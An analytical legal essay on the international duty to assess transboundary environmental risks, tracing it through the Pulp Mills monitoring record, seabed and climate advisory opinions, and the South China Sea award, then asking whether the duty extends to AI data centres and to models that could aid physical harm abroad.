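Grant and colleagues find this strictness about timing notable because states have so much freedom over what an assessment contains. They explain it by assessment's role in settling disputes. Most disputes over rivers never reach a court. By August 2021, only three of the 37 parties to the 1997 UN watercourses convention had accepted its optional provision for compulsory settlement by a court or arbitrators. The others must usually negotiate, and a neighbouring state cannot negotiate properly if it lacks the facts or if the project is already built.

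On this account, a late assessment does not cure the breach, but it can still show which slopes need stabilising, provide a baseline for the next stage of work, and help a court calculate compensation. Another state can also use it as evidence against the state that commissioned it, as Nicaragua did when it relied on Costa Rica's own study to argue that the road was doing harm. A government in breach therefore has some reason not to commission an assessment, unless judges treat that failure as further carelessness.

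Grant and colleagues also rely on what they call the "at-own-risk" principle. In 1991 the Court warned Denmark that it might have to modify or dismantle a planned bridge over the Great Belt strait if the bridge violated Finland's rights. India and Pakistan both accepted the principle in their dispute over the Kishenganga dam. Pakistan feared that India would later call halting the project "inequitable" because India had already spent so much on it. Grant and colleagues conclude that completing a project does not change the legal consequences of a breach.

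The principle that a state builds at its own risk protects a neighbour that can prove a substantive breach, but not one that can prove only that an assessment was missing or late. Uruguay built at its own risk, yet the Court let the mill stand because the breach was only procedural. A neighbour that cannot prove a substantive breach has to rely on getting the assessment early, when a tannery can still be moved by changing the plans.

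### Joint monitoring on the River Uruguay

Three months after the 2010 judgment, the two countries' presidents agreed to monitor the mill together. Their *Agreement signed by the Presidents* (2010) also covered the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, an Argentine tributary, and later other sites in each country in turn. It set up a committee within CARU, with two scientists from each country, that could inspect each site up to twelve times a year. The national authority on the site's side of the river would take every sample in duplicate and give one to the committee. Argentina had wanted a permanent monitoring system inside the mill but did not get it, according to MercoPress (2010), a news agency in Montevideo.

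The committee included experts who had worked for each side. MercoPress named Juan Carlos Colombo, who had advised Argentina in the court case, among the first four members. Eugenio Lorenzo, a later member, had been on Uruguay's team. Opposing experts have good reason to check each other's work, but a committee split two against two can easily fail to agree on what to publish.

The *Agreement by exchange of notes* (2010) between the foreign ministers of Argentina and Uruguay made early warning of breaches the common aim of monitoring at the Botnia pulp mill and in the river nearby, and required the results to be public. Sampling began in June 2011, but the governments published nothing jointly for more than five years. EcoAméricas (2012) reported that Argentina was accusing Uruguay of "permanently obstructing" the monitoring, while a Uruguayan delegate to CARU, the two countries' river commission,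 told MercoPress (2013) that Argentina was the one refusing to publish. Argentina then released the findings of its own two committee members. According to Notife's *La confirmación sobre Botnia*, they concluded that the mill was polluting the river with phosphorus and phenols and that its hot wastewater was causing damage.

CARU (2016) summarised the first joint results, which covered 50 visits to the mill up to July 2015. Accredited Canadian laboratories did most of the analysis. The concentrations of phosphorus and phenols in the process wastewater were within the limits on every visit. However, the total weight of phosphorus released in a day, which also depends on the volume of wastewater, was above the permitted monthly average on three of the 50 days. These results do not flatly contradict the Argentine scientists, because a factory can add phosphorus to a river without breaking its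 permit.

CARU's *Informe de incumplimientos normativos reportados en el monitoreo de los efluentes* (2025) extends the record to 122 visits, ending in December 2021. It lists twelve breaches of the quality standards for discharges from the site, including three for oil and grease and two for temperature. The phosphorus load exceeded the monthly average limit of 74 kilograms a day on eight visits, peaking at 110 kilograms in December 2016. CARU cautions that this comparison is approximate, since one day's sample cannot establish a monthly average.

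The total of twelve is almost certainly too low. In 2016 CARU reported that inspectors had found coarse solids in the outflow channel several times before May 2014, but the 2025 list includes no such cases before 2018. However, one entry on the list may be an error that makes the total too high. It gives chromium at 220 milligrams per litre in August 2017, 220 times the limit, and CARU offers no explanation. If someone wrote milligrams instead of micrograms, the discharge was well within the limit.

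The coarse solids are also the clearest case of monitoring that led to changes at the plant. The mill installed movable screens in May 2014 and permanent ones that August, and the problem had stopped by the time of the 2016 summary. It returned in 2018, 2019 and 2020, which a study done only before construction, or only in the first years of operation, would have missed.

At the mouth of the Gualeguaychú, an Argentine tributary, CARU counted 505 results outside the standards over the same period, about forty times as many as for the mill's wastewater. The two counts can't be used to compare how polluted the waters were, because CARU judged the tributary by Argentine standards for drinking and bathing water, which set a chromium limit one-twentieth of the limit for the mill's discharge.

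The results for the River Uruguay itself are the hardest to use, because the 2016 summary combined all the sampling points, so readers could not tell whether the water was worse below the mill than above it. Between September 2012 and April 2015 the scientists sampled 32 points along 26 kilometres of river. Iron levels were often outside the standards, and levels of oil and grease, dissolved oxygen and phenols sometimes were. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista complained that the summary did not show how serious the contamination was.

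Publication has stayed slow. The 2019 results for the river appeared in *Monitoreo en el río Uruguay en la zona de influencia* (González, Juárez and colleagues, 2024), and environmental groups have accused CARU of hiding its findings, according to El Día's *Vuelven a denunciar que la CARU “esconde el resultado de los análisis*. Residents on either bank had no early warning, though officials may have, since the mill got its screens two years before the first joint publication.

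### When a project grows

The Court has not said how large a change must be before a state has to assess a project again. Its 2015 statement to Costa Rica about further works on the road suggests that the original test applies again to each change. Alan Boyle, whom Grant and colleagues quote, adds that a complex project may need several assessments, or a revision of the first, before it opens.

The question soon arose at the mill, when its owner, by then the Finnish company UPM, asked to increase production. Uruguay took the request to CARU in mid-2012. Uruguay maintained that Argentina had let the first 180-day period pass without objecting, according to Notife's *Una polémica que amaga reaparecer*, but an Argentine delegate said the matter was still with the foreign ministries. Reuters reported that Uruguay then provisionally allowed about 100,000 extra tonnes a year, roughly half of what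 UPM wanted. The increase took effect in June 2014, after the mill met additional environmental conditions. According to MercoPress (2014), Argentina threatened to return to the Court, arguing that Uruguay had ignored both the river treaty and the 2010 judgment. The Court has never ruled on the expansion.

The monitoring data do not show that the expansion made things worse. Six of the eight high phosphorus readings came after June 2014, but so did about 70 per cent of the visits.

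UPM has since applied to raise its limit from 1.3 million to 1.5 million tonnes, and Uruguay's environment minister has said that the plan would not increase discharges into the river, El Cronista reports. For that to be true, the mill would have to cut its discharge per tonne of pulp by about 13 per cent. The new limit would be about 50 per cent above the mill's original capacity of about a million tonnes. A government that screened each increase separately might find every one minor, so a careful government would compare the enlarged mill with the one originally assessed.

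### How accurate are the predictions?

Follow-up also makes it possible to audit an assessment by comparing its predictions with what happened. Early audits found that most predictions could not be tested. Ronald Bisset (1984) reported on four large British developments whose assessments contained 791 predictions. Only 77 were testable, and 57 of those were probably accurate, which is 74 per cent of the testable predictions but 7 per cent of the total. A prediction such as "some disturbance to fish" is so vague that it could hardly be proved wrong, and even a precise prediction can't be checked unless someone measures the right thing afterwards.

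Ralf Buckley (1991) audited environmental impact predictions across Australia, including only those that were important, numerical and testable. Their accuracy, measured by how close each prediction came to the actual impact, averaged 44 per cent. It was 53 per cent where the impact was as expected or milder and 33 per cent where it was worse, so the predictions were least accurate in the cases that matter most to a neighbour. Buckley could test only projects with usable monitoring data, and these projects may not be typical.

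Both audits are more than thirty years old, and modelling has improved since. But better models do not help when a study makes no prediction, and UN Environment found in 2018 that many assessments still only locate or count species.

An inaccurate assessment can still be useful if it leads to a better project. Stephen Jay and colleagues (2007) reviewed the research and concluded that assessment had a relatively weak influence on planning decisions. That probably understates its effect, since a developer who expects an assessment may drop the worst site before applying, and this change would not appear in a study of official decisions. But it is also hard to show that the developer dropped the site because of the expected assessment.

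### Can developers assess their own projects?

The developer usually pays for the assessment and often supplies the monitoring data. One objection is that the developer will look least carefully where it expects bad news. Defenders reply that the developer knows the plant best, and that officials, neighbours and the public can expose a dishonest study once they read it.

The dispute over nonylphenols, compounds from industrial detergents that can disrupt hormones in fish, shows how much depends on what people choose to measure. Argentine scientists found them in the river, with the highest levels close to the mill and just downstream. Uruguay answered with sworn statements from Botnia officials that the mill had never used such detergents. The Court found no clear evidence linking the compounds to the mill. The officials may well have been telling the truth, but the 2016 summary does not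 settle the matter, because the more than one hundred substances and properties it lists as measured at the mill include detergents and phenolic substances as groups, but not nonylphenols.

Outside reviewers can also depend on the company for basic facts. Some of the mill's discharge limits apply per tonne of pulp, so the joint committee needed production figures to check compliance. It asked CARU for the figures but still did not have them when it delivered its results in 2016.

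Disclosure therefore keeps a developer in check only if somebody else has the data, the skill and a reason to find fault. A lender can sometimes do this. Before the mills opened, the International Finance Corporation commissioned its own study of them from the consultants EcoMetrix. The study found that phenols were already frequently above CARU's standard, which later weakened Argentina's claim that the mill was to blame. But a lender also wants its project to succeed, and the government that reviews the assessment may want that too.

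The neighbouring state has the strongest motive to look for mistakes, though it may also exaggerate them. Duplicate samples guard well against bias on either side, because each state can have the same water tested without having to trust the other's figures. Customary law does not clearly require duplicate samples, and Argentina obtained them only through a separate agreement after four years of litigation.

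## Does the duty cover global harm and private companies?

The duty to assess covers harm beyond a neighbour's territory, including harm to the deep seabed and the climate. It binds only states, but a state breaches it by failing to regulate the companies under its control. Courts have developed these rules since 2011, mostly in advisory opinions and in rulings on the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it is less certain how many of them are customary law.

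### Mining companies and their sponsors

No state owns the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which the 1982 convention calls "the Area". A private company may mine there only if a state sponsors it. In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained what the sponsor must do.

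A mining company is not a party to the convention, so the convention's rules apply to it mainly through the national law of the state that sponsors it. That state must "ensure" that the company complies. The chamber treated this as an obligation of conduct, so the state is not liable for every violation. The chamber thought liability that broad would be unreasonable, but it also thought it unsatisfactory to let a state excuse itself by saying that private conduct is not its own.

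Suppose a sponsored company breaks its permit and buries a stretch of seabed in sediment. The sponsoring state is not liable for the damage if it had passed laws and taken administrative measures reasonably suited to securing compliance. If it had no mining law and never inspected the company's ship, it could be liable for its own failure.

A company must submit an environmental impact assessment with its application to mine, and its sponsoring state must ensure that it does. The chamber added that assessment is also "a general obligation under customary international law", citing only *Pulp Mills*, which concerned harm to a neighbour. It said that the same reasoning "may also apply" to areas beyond national jurisdiction, and that the Court's words "shared resource" may cover minerals that belong to humanity as a whole. The chamber worded this extension cautiously and offered no state practice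 to support it. The extension still makes sense, because without it a state could take less care where no neighbour could complain. The high seas biodiversity agreement has since given its parties detailed rules for such assessments.

The chamber also described how to monitor mining. The company and its sponsor help set up one zone that shows the effects of mining and another that remains undisturbed. Comparing the two would help scientists separate the effects of mining from natural changes.

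The chamber held that developing and developed sponsors have the same general responsibilities. Otherwise, companies from rich countries could set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get lighter regulation, and the poorer states would become sponsors "of convenience". The one difference it allowed is that the precaution a sponsor must take can depend on its scientific and technical capability.

### Artificial islands on coral reefs

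From the end of 2013, China built about 12.8 square kilometres of land on seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, using dredged coral, sand and rock. The Philippines challenged the construction in an arbitration, but China did not take part. The Permanent Court of Arbitration administered the case and published the award as *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016).

Article 206 of the 1982 convention applies to activities under a state's jurisdiction or control, so it bound China even though China maintained that the islands were its own and that it could build on them as it wished. Under the article, a state must assess a planned activity, as far as practicable, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. The Philippines therefore did not have to prove that the damaged reefs belonged to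 it. The tribunal held that, given the scale of the building, China could not reasonably have believed that significant and harmful changes were unlikely.

Article 206 also requires the state to communicate the results, and the tribunal found that China had breached this duty. It had asked China for a copy of any assessment and received none. Under the convention, the report goes to the competent international organisations, which should make it available to all states, whereas the Court's 2015 test requires a government to notify only the affected neighbour.

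The case also shows why outsiders need to see an assessment. Chinese scientists said that the builders had tried to avoid the spawning seasons of red snapper and tuna, but the tribunal's experts found from satellite and aerial images that construction had continued in those months. A Chinese agency called the damage "partial, temporary, controllable, and recoverable", but the experts expected the largest coral colonies to take more than a century to regrow. The experts could test these claims because the dredging was visible from above. When a hazardous activity happens indoors, outsiders may have little besides the assessment to go on.

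Scanlon and Beckman (2018) argue in *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate* that the tribunal could have taken approaches that protected the sea better, such as inferring from China's silence that no adequate assessment existed. The International Court of Justice did something similar in 2015 when it refused to accept Costa Rica's unsupported claim to have made a preliminary assessment. The tribunal cited that ruling but left open whether China had done a study. Its approach still gives states a reason to publish, because a party to the convention breaches Article 206 if it keeps an assessment secret, even an excellent one.

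### Harm from many sources

Suppose three countries share the tannery's river, each with an identical tannery, and fish begin to die when the added chromium passes 0.05 milligrams per litre. In the dry season one tannery adds 0.02 milligrams per litre, but all three together add about 0.06, which is enough to kill fish. No tannery would kill the fish alone, so each government could decide that its own tannery needed no assessment.

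ITLOS dealt with this problem in its climate opinion of 21 May 2024, which a commission of small island states had requested (*Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31*, 2024). The judges treated greenhouse gas emissions as pollution of the sea and said that activities that are insignificant in isolation "may produce significant effects if evaluated in interaction with other activities". On this approach, each of the three governments has to assess its tannery together with the other two.

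The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties to confront climate change* explains that whether an activity may cause such harm is an objective question of fact and science. A state has some discretion in answering it, but precaution may narrow that discretion. States must also monitor the activities they permit and publish reports on them, according to IISD's *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change*.

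The 2024 opinion interprets a treaty, but the International Court of Justice applied the same idea to customary law in its July 2025 climate opinion. Some governments had argued that the customary duty to prevent harm covers only direct cross-border damage, and that climate change is different because it is cumulative and global. The Court disagreed, pointing out that its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons had already extended the duty to areas beyond national control.

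The Court held that a risk of significant harm can arise from the combined acts of many states and private actors, even if any one state's share is hard to identify. States must therefore assess the possible cumulative effects of planned activities under their jurisdiction or control (para. 276).

In 2025 the Court was explaining when a state has to take care, whereas in the earlier judgments it was deciding whether a state had proved harm. This difference explains the apparent conflict with those judgments, which gave weight to the mill's 0.08 per cent of the phosphorus and the road's 2 per cent at most of the sediment. Proof is still a serious obstacle to compensation. To obtain reparation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and its loss, though it may sue one responsible state without suing all the others.

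### How much care a state must take

The Court called the standard of due diligence for protecting the climate "stringent" because the risk is urgent, affects every state and is scientifically beyond dispute. Other global risks do not necessarily attract the same standard. The Court said that, in general, a state must take more care as the probability and seriousness of the possible harm increase.

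A state's duty includes regulating private companies and enforcing those regulations. The Court reasoned that a state breaches this duty by failing to regulate, so it considered irrelevant some governments' objection that a company's emissions are not the state's own conduct. A government that licenses oil exploration or subsidises fossil fuels may be responsible for that decision even if the company's emissions are not attributed to it.

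A government must also "actively pursue" the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and serious the harm is, so staying ignorant does not protect it. For climate change, the Court considered the best available science to be the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The Court expects states to use readily available technology that can reduce a risk, although the cost may affect what is reasonable to ask of a poor state.

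The Court also accepted that a state may not be at fault if it lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it properly. This could revive the problem of sponsors of convenience, because a company might move a risky activity to a state from which the law expects less. The Court limited this risk by saying that scarce resources do not justify a general exemption and that states must take more care as their capacity grows. It did not specifically address companies that move to find weaker regulation.

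The Court also gave precaution a larger role than in *Pulp Mills*, where it said only that a precautionary approach might help to interpret the river treaty. In 2011 the seabed chamber had called precaution an integral part of due diligence and held that a sponsor must act on "plausible indications of potential risks" even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The Court adopted this reasoning in 2025. If early studies suggested that a new tanning chemical might wipe out a species of fish, the government could not use the remaining uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

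The chamber had also seen a trend towards precaution becoming customary law, but the Court treated precaution only as a principle that guides how states apply other rules. It did not say that the government licensing the chemical would have to prove it safe.

### What the Court changed in the 2015 test

In paragraphs 295 to 299 of the climate opinion, the Court returned to the duties in its 2015 test. Its most important addition, in paragraph 297, is that the duty to assess industrial activities that may harm another state reflects "a more general rule", under which states must assess environmental risks. This rule still concerns the environment, but it does not require the harm to cross a border and is not confined to individual projects. The Court derived it from its own two judgments and again cited no state practice in which governments had assessed such risks.

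The Court also allowed assessments to take more forms. A state may assess greenhouse gas emissions through general procedures that cover different kinds of activity, so a government could study its whole gas-fired heating programme without commissioning a report on each boiler. Foster suggests in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that such procedures might include assessing a decision to reopen bidding for oil and gas exploration across a country.

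General procedures do not replace all individual studies. The Court considered it "important" that all states require assessments of "particularly significant" proposed activities that contribute to emissions, but it did not define these words or set a threshold in tonnes. The opinion therefore leaves unclear whether the oil site at Horse Hill in England is significant enough. Burning the site's oil would release more than 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Foster reports, however, that two of the judges, Dalveer Bhandari and Sarah Cleveland, said in a joint declaration that governments must consider the burning of fossil fuels when they license production.

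The Court also left out parts of the earlier law. It did not repeat the first step of the 2015 test, which requires a state to check for a risk before starting an activity. The duty to seek scientific information serves much of the same purpose, and the Court added in paragraph 300 that whether a significant risk exists "should be determined objectively". Its passage on assessment also did not repeat the *Pulp Mills* requirement to monitor a project throughout its life where necessary, though the Court required effective monitoring elsewhere in the opinion.

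The omission that could matter most to a neighbouring state is that the climate opinion does not make notification depend on an assessment confirming the risk, as the 2015 judgment did. Under paragraph 299, the duty to notify arises if a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to consult to decide how to prevent it. Read literally, this would let a neighbour complain that it was not notified even if no assessment had been done. It would also meet much of Judge Donoghue's objection to the 2015 requirement that assessment come first. But the Court cited the 2015 judgment as its authority and did not say that it was changing the rule, so a government could argue that the duty still arises only after an assessment confirms the risk.

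The Court largely kept the existing law on what an assessment must contain. It quoted the passage that leaves the specific content to each state, and added that an assessment of climate effects must take account of the specific character of that risk.

### Can a court tell whether a state has complied?

The Court admitted that applying due diligence may be "a complex operation", but thought that the elements it had listed would guide states. In *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) finds no concrete method in the opinion for deciding whether a state has done enough. He warns that opposing sides in climate negotiations could draw arguments from general statements about capability and fairness.

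One possible method is to calculate each state's fair share of global emission cuts. The Dutch Supreme Court came close to this in the 2019 *Urgenda* case, when it held that the Netherlands had to cut emissions by 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020. Few courts have followed it, and most have feared that setting a target would exceed their role or competence. In the 2025 proceedings, Judge Georg Nolte rejected the idea that customary law alone could produce fixed targets, because judges would then have to make climate policy.

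Mayer thinks the Court hinted at another method, in which judges look for several signs of whether a state is making a proper effort. They could ask whether it has a long-term strategy, whether its policies match its own targets and whether it requires environmental impact assessments. Repeated failures would create a presumption that the state is not exercising due diligence, which the state could try to rebut. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in 2024, when it found that Switzerland had failed to protect people because there were critical gaps in its climate measures.

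Suppose a government approves ten large power stations and studies the climate effects of only two. One missing study might be an oversight, but eight would suggest that the government was not taking the risk seriously. A court could establish this from the files without deciding how much electricity the country needs.

Foster takes a more favourable view of the opinion. She identifies seven elements that determine what due diligence requires, including appropriate measures, scientific information and notification, and sees due diligence emerging as a regulatory standard across international law. But a judge could not tell from these elements alone how to weigh a strong assessment law against weak limits on emissions.

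Courts can therefore use Mayer's method to test whether a state assesses risks, but it is less useful for testing whether the state's overall effort is enough, because a government could produce careful studies and still allow very high emissions. The method works unusually well for climate change because states have agreed on treaties, a temperature goal and a scientific body. Judges would have much less to measure a state's conduct against if a newer global danger lacked these benchmarks.

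### How far the opinions settle customary law

These advisory opinions are not binding, but they are evidence of customary law. The evidence is strongest for the basic duty to prevent significant environmental harm. The Court recorded that participants in the 2025 proceedings generally agreed this duty is customary. Most also accepted that it applies to climate change, but others disputed this, so the Court was settling a disagreement on that point.

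The general rule on assessing environmental risks has less support. Neither the seabed chamber nor the Court examined state practice on assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than independent investigations would be. The Court also said it gives "great weight" to how ITLOS interprets the 1982 convention. This helps keep the law consistent, but an error by one court could spread to the other.

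The rule may gain support as other courts and governments respond to it. As of August 2026, a fourth request for an advisory opinion on climate change was pending in Africa, according to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). The resulting opinion could supply some of the missing evidence if it examined what governments do and why, but it would add little if it only cited the first three opinions.

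The source of the rule matters most for states outside the climate treaties. Mayer and Foster both give the example of the United States, which customary law would still bind after it left the Paris Agreement. The Court said that a non-party that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has "the full burden" of showing that its policies meet its customary obligations. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof. If it does, such a state could not simply wait for an injured country to prove carelessness, and its record of assessing the risks would be part of its defence.

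## Does the existing duty already apply to AI models?

The customary duty to assess already covers the data centres where companies train and run AI models, if the centres' pollution or water use risks significant environmental harm abroad. It is unsettled whether the duty also covers what the models themselves can do. The argument that it does is reasonable if a model could help someone cause physical harm in another country, such as an epidemic or a power cut, but weak if the harm would be economic or political.

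An AI model is a computer program that acquires its abilities by training on large amounts of data, so even its developers do not know in advance everything it can do. Suppose a company trains a powerful general-purpose model and plans to release it worldwide. Some of its engineers suspect it could help a small group make a dangerous virus or break into the control system of a foreign waterworks. Does customary law require the company's government to find out whether the model can do these things before it is released?

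### Data centres

The law treats a data centre like any other industrial plant. If it takes cooling water from a river that two countries share, or if exhaust from its generators drifts over a border, the 2015 test applies to it as it would to a tannery. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion extends the duty to greenhouse gas emissions, even though no single data centre changes the climate.

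*Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* examines 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025. It estimates that in their first year these projects would shift 21.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and 1.78 billion litres of water use across borders, and concludes that these volumes meet the threshold of "appreciable harm". But the Court's threshold is "significant" harm, and totals across all the projects do not show whether any single state suffers it. The water averages about 7 million litres per project, roughly three Olympic swimming pools, which would matter only to a neighbour sharing a scarce source. The carbon dioxide averages about 87,000 tonnes per project, around a sixth of what burning the Horse Hill oil would release each year. A very large data centre running on gas could be one of the "particularly significant" projects that the Court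 wants states to assess, but an average one might not be.

Someone has to test the model to find out whether it can help a person make a virus, because an assessment of the building would not reveal this.

### Physical harm through misuse

The company's work clearly falls under a state's jurisdiction. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) treats territory as conclusive evidence of jurisdiction. If a company has its headquarters in one country and rents computers in another, both states may have jurisdiction, in which case each must comply with the duty to prevent harm. In practice, the state with the headquarters can more easily demand test results, since the owner of the computers may not know what its customers are training.

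Under the duty to prevent harm, a state answers for its own failure to regulate, so the injured state would not have to show that the company acted on the government's behalf, which would be very difficult. As *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains, international law attributes a private group's conduct to a state only if the state had "effective control" over it, and in 1986 the Court held that financing an armed group, equipping it and selecting its targets was not enough.

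Foreseeable risk is harder to establish. The Commission's definition includes a low probability of disastrous harm, which fits an AI-assisted epidemic well. AI's absence from the 2001 text doesn't matter, because the Commission chose not to list hazardous activities, partly because changing technology would soon make any list out of date. But the Commission explained in the same passage that an activity's risk depends mainly on how, where and for what purpose it is carried out. Unlike a tannery, a general-purpose model has millions of possible uses, most of which its developer will never hear about.

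The developer decides how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off users. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and try to remove the safeguards, and neither the developer nor its government can recall the model. The risk can therefore depend on the form of release, and a government that waits until the weights are public has lost its main chance to prevent harm.

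Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *Handle with Care* that a state should know an AI system may fail in situations its developers did not train it for, because such failures are well documented. On this view almost any AI error is foreseeable, so only the seriousness of the possible harm would distinguish a dangerous model from a poor translation program. Members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, are more doubtful in Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*. They point out that states usually answer for foreseeable harm, whereas AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, may behave unpredictably. But a state can foresee a type of harm without predicting each event. In 2015, for example, the Court inferred the road's risk from its size and location without asking which slope would collapse.

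An epidemic or a poisoned water supply would easily count as significant harm, but less clearly as environmental harm. The Court's test for an assessment refers to activities that could harm another state's environment, but its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". Harm from a virus fits that description better than harm from a power cut. The Commission's articles are broader because they also protect people and property.

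However, the Commission's articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". Chromium flows downstream on its own, whereas a model sends text or computer code abroad, and often a person must act on it before it causes harm. One could argue that code that opens a valve in a foreign waterworks has a physical consequence there. The commentary accepts that a causal chain can have several intermediate links, but the links it describes are physical.

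The causal link is easier to establish before an attack than after one. Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a virus in a given year without the model and a 3 in 1,000 chance with it. Before the release, a careful government needs to know only that the model could triple the risk. After a successful attack by a group that used the model, there is a one in three chance that the group would have succeeded without it. A state claiming compensation would struggle to prove that the link is "sufficiently direct and certain", as the Court requires.

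*Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (Marques, 2026) adds that the complexity of machine-learning systems makes it hard to trace how they reached a result. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that legal scholars have paid far more attention to preventing AI harm than to compensation and liability afterwards, particularly when the harm crosses borders. A state that can't rely on compensation if it is harmed has more reason to want an assessment before a model is released.

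### Economic and political harm

A foreign group might use a model to flood an election with false stories, or an AI trading system might cause heavy losses abroad. The physical limit in the Commission's articles excludes most such harm, but Coco and Dias think the customary no-harm rule is wider. They quote Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's early work and wrote in 1983 that nobody had intended to confine the topic to physical uses of territory. They also cite UN surveys that mention claims for lost revenue, relocation costs and anxiety about nuclear damage.

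This evidence gives the argument only weak support. The Commission considered Quentin-Baxter's wider topic and still chose the physical limit, though Coco and Dias say it did so for practical purposes. Anxiety about radiation and the cost of moving people away from danger usually result from a physical hazard. The example of lost revenue comes from one judge's separate opinion in a dispute over a sea boundary. Coco and Dias also mention a 1936 treaty in which states promised to prevent certain harmful radio broadcasts from their territory, but a treaty about one medium does not show that states accepted a general rule about harmful information.

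The rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949) supports a stronger argument for covering some political harm, because it protects other states' rights and doesn't depend on physical damage. Every state has a right to be free from coercive interference in its affairs, so a government that knowingly lets a group on its territory use AI to disrupt a foreign election may breach this rule. But the rule covers only acts that violate a right, so it wouldn't apply if a new model put a neighbouring state's translators out of work through ordinary competition.

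Coco and Dias also hold that a state breaches the *Corfu Channel* rule only once the harmful act takes place. If so, the rule gives a government good reason to study a model, but failing to do so does not in itself breach it. They say the same of the no-harm rule, which they think a state breaches only if it has also failed to pay compensation. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's later view that a state can breach its duty to prevent environmental harm without causing any. Roma Tre University (2025) treats this as a feature of due diligence generally.

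### The case for extension

The main argument for extending the duty to AI models is that due diligence did not begin as environmental law. Ridings's *La diligence due en droit international* traces it to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality in war and the protection of foreigners, and *Corfu Channel* concerned sea mines. If states already had to take care over warships, riots and mines, and must study a tannery that might kill fish across the border, there is no obvious reason why their duty should exclude a new technology that could do as much damage, such as an AI model that might help kill people in another country.

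In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his colleagues on the International Law Commission that several states had taken this broad view in the climate proceedings, arguing that due diligence extends beyond purely environmental harm. Coco and Dias apply due diligence directly to AI and list impact assessments, testing and continued oversight among the measures that states may have to take.

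Even if the duty to prevent harm extends to AI, the duty to assess might not. Oyarzábal suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation. Prevention would then be the version of it developed in environmental law, and the duty to assess would belong to that version, so the company's government would have to take care over the model but would not owe its neighbours an environmental impact assessment. Judge Donoghue's view that assessment is part of due diligence largely removes this difference, because a government that has never examined the model can hardly show that it took care. It would need to study the risk in some way, though not necessarily through environmental law's report and procedures.

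### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, though they do not claim that this is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In their view, the precautionary principle requires states to act on grave but uncertain threats, and the right to life gives people a way to enforce that duty.

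The first step is to show that precaution applies outside environmental law. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, world trade rules on food safety, and European Union case law on public health. Their footnotes also cite opposing authorities. Arie Trouwborst, a legal scholar, wrote in 2007 that precaution in general international law is restricted to the environment. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal body found that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation". The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion does not provide that formulation, since the court used precaution to guide how states apply other rules. A state that already has a duty of care must therefore carry it out cautiously, but precaution alone probably does not create a duty for AI.

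The second step is to show that precaution requires action rather than merely permitting it. Druzin and colleagues rely on the Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty "shall not" be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures, and on the 2011 seabed opinion, which made precaution part of due diligence. They acknowledge a weaker reading, under which precaution only helps a state justify restrictions that another state challenges under trade law. They would also like precaution to require developers to prove their products safe before release, but concede that this interpretation lacks sufficient international support.

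Critics object that precaution would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative harm. John McGinnis, a law professor, thinks governments should postpone regulating AI for existential risk until they know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a large margin of safety for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. McGinnis's objection is also much weaker against an assessment than against a ban, because governments would learn more by doing an assessment.

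The right to life is the more promising part of Druzin and colleagues' argument. It is customary law, and it requires states to protect people from private companies as well as from officials. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that this duty covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. The Committee has since considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to dangerous activities such as a waste site and a reservoir, and expects states to regulate their licensing, operation and supervision. Druzin and colleagues conclude from this that states have an ongoing duty to assess AI's risks, which would not depend on environmental harm.

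The comparison has limits. People understood how a reservoir could flood the homes below it, while researchers still disagree about whether AI could cause extinction. In policing cases, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to life, and the Committee endorsed precaution only when discussing environmental threats. People abroad may also be unable to rely on the right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant environmental damage to people outside its territory, but in 2024 the European Court refused to let young people in Portugal sue other European states over their emissions.

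The argument would be stronger if it concerned a narrower danger than extinction. If tests show that a model gives useful help in making a virus, the threat to life is reasonably foreseeable, and a court would not need to settle the debate about superintelligence. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* summarises a 2026 report by the UN human rights office, which says that states should systematically prevent, assess and remedy the human rights risks of AI. The report is only guidance, however, and because human rights law protects individuals, it would not necessarily entitle a neighbouring government to see the results of an assessment.

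### The case against extension

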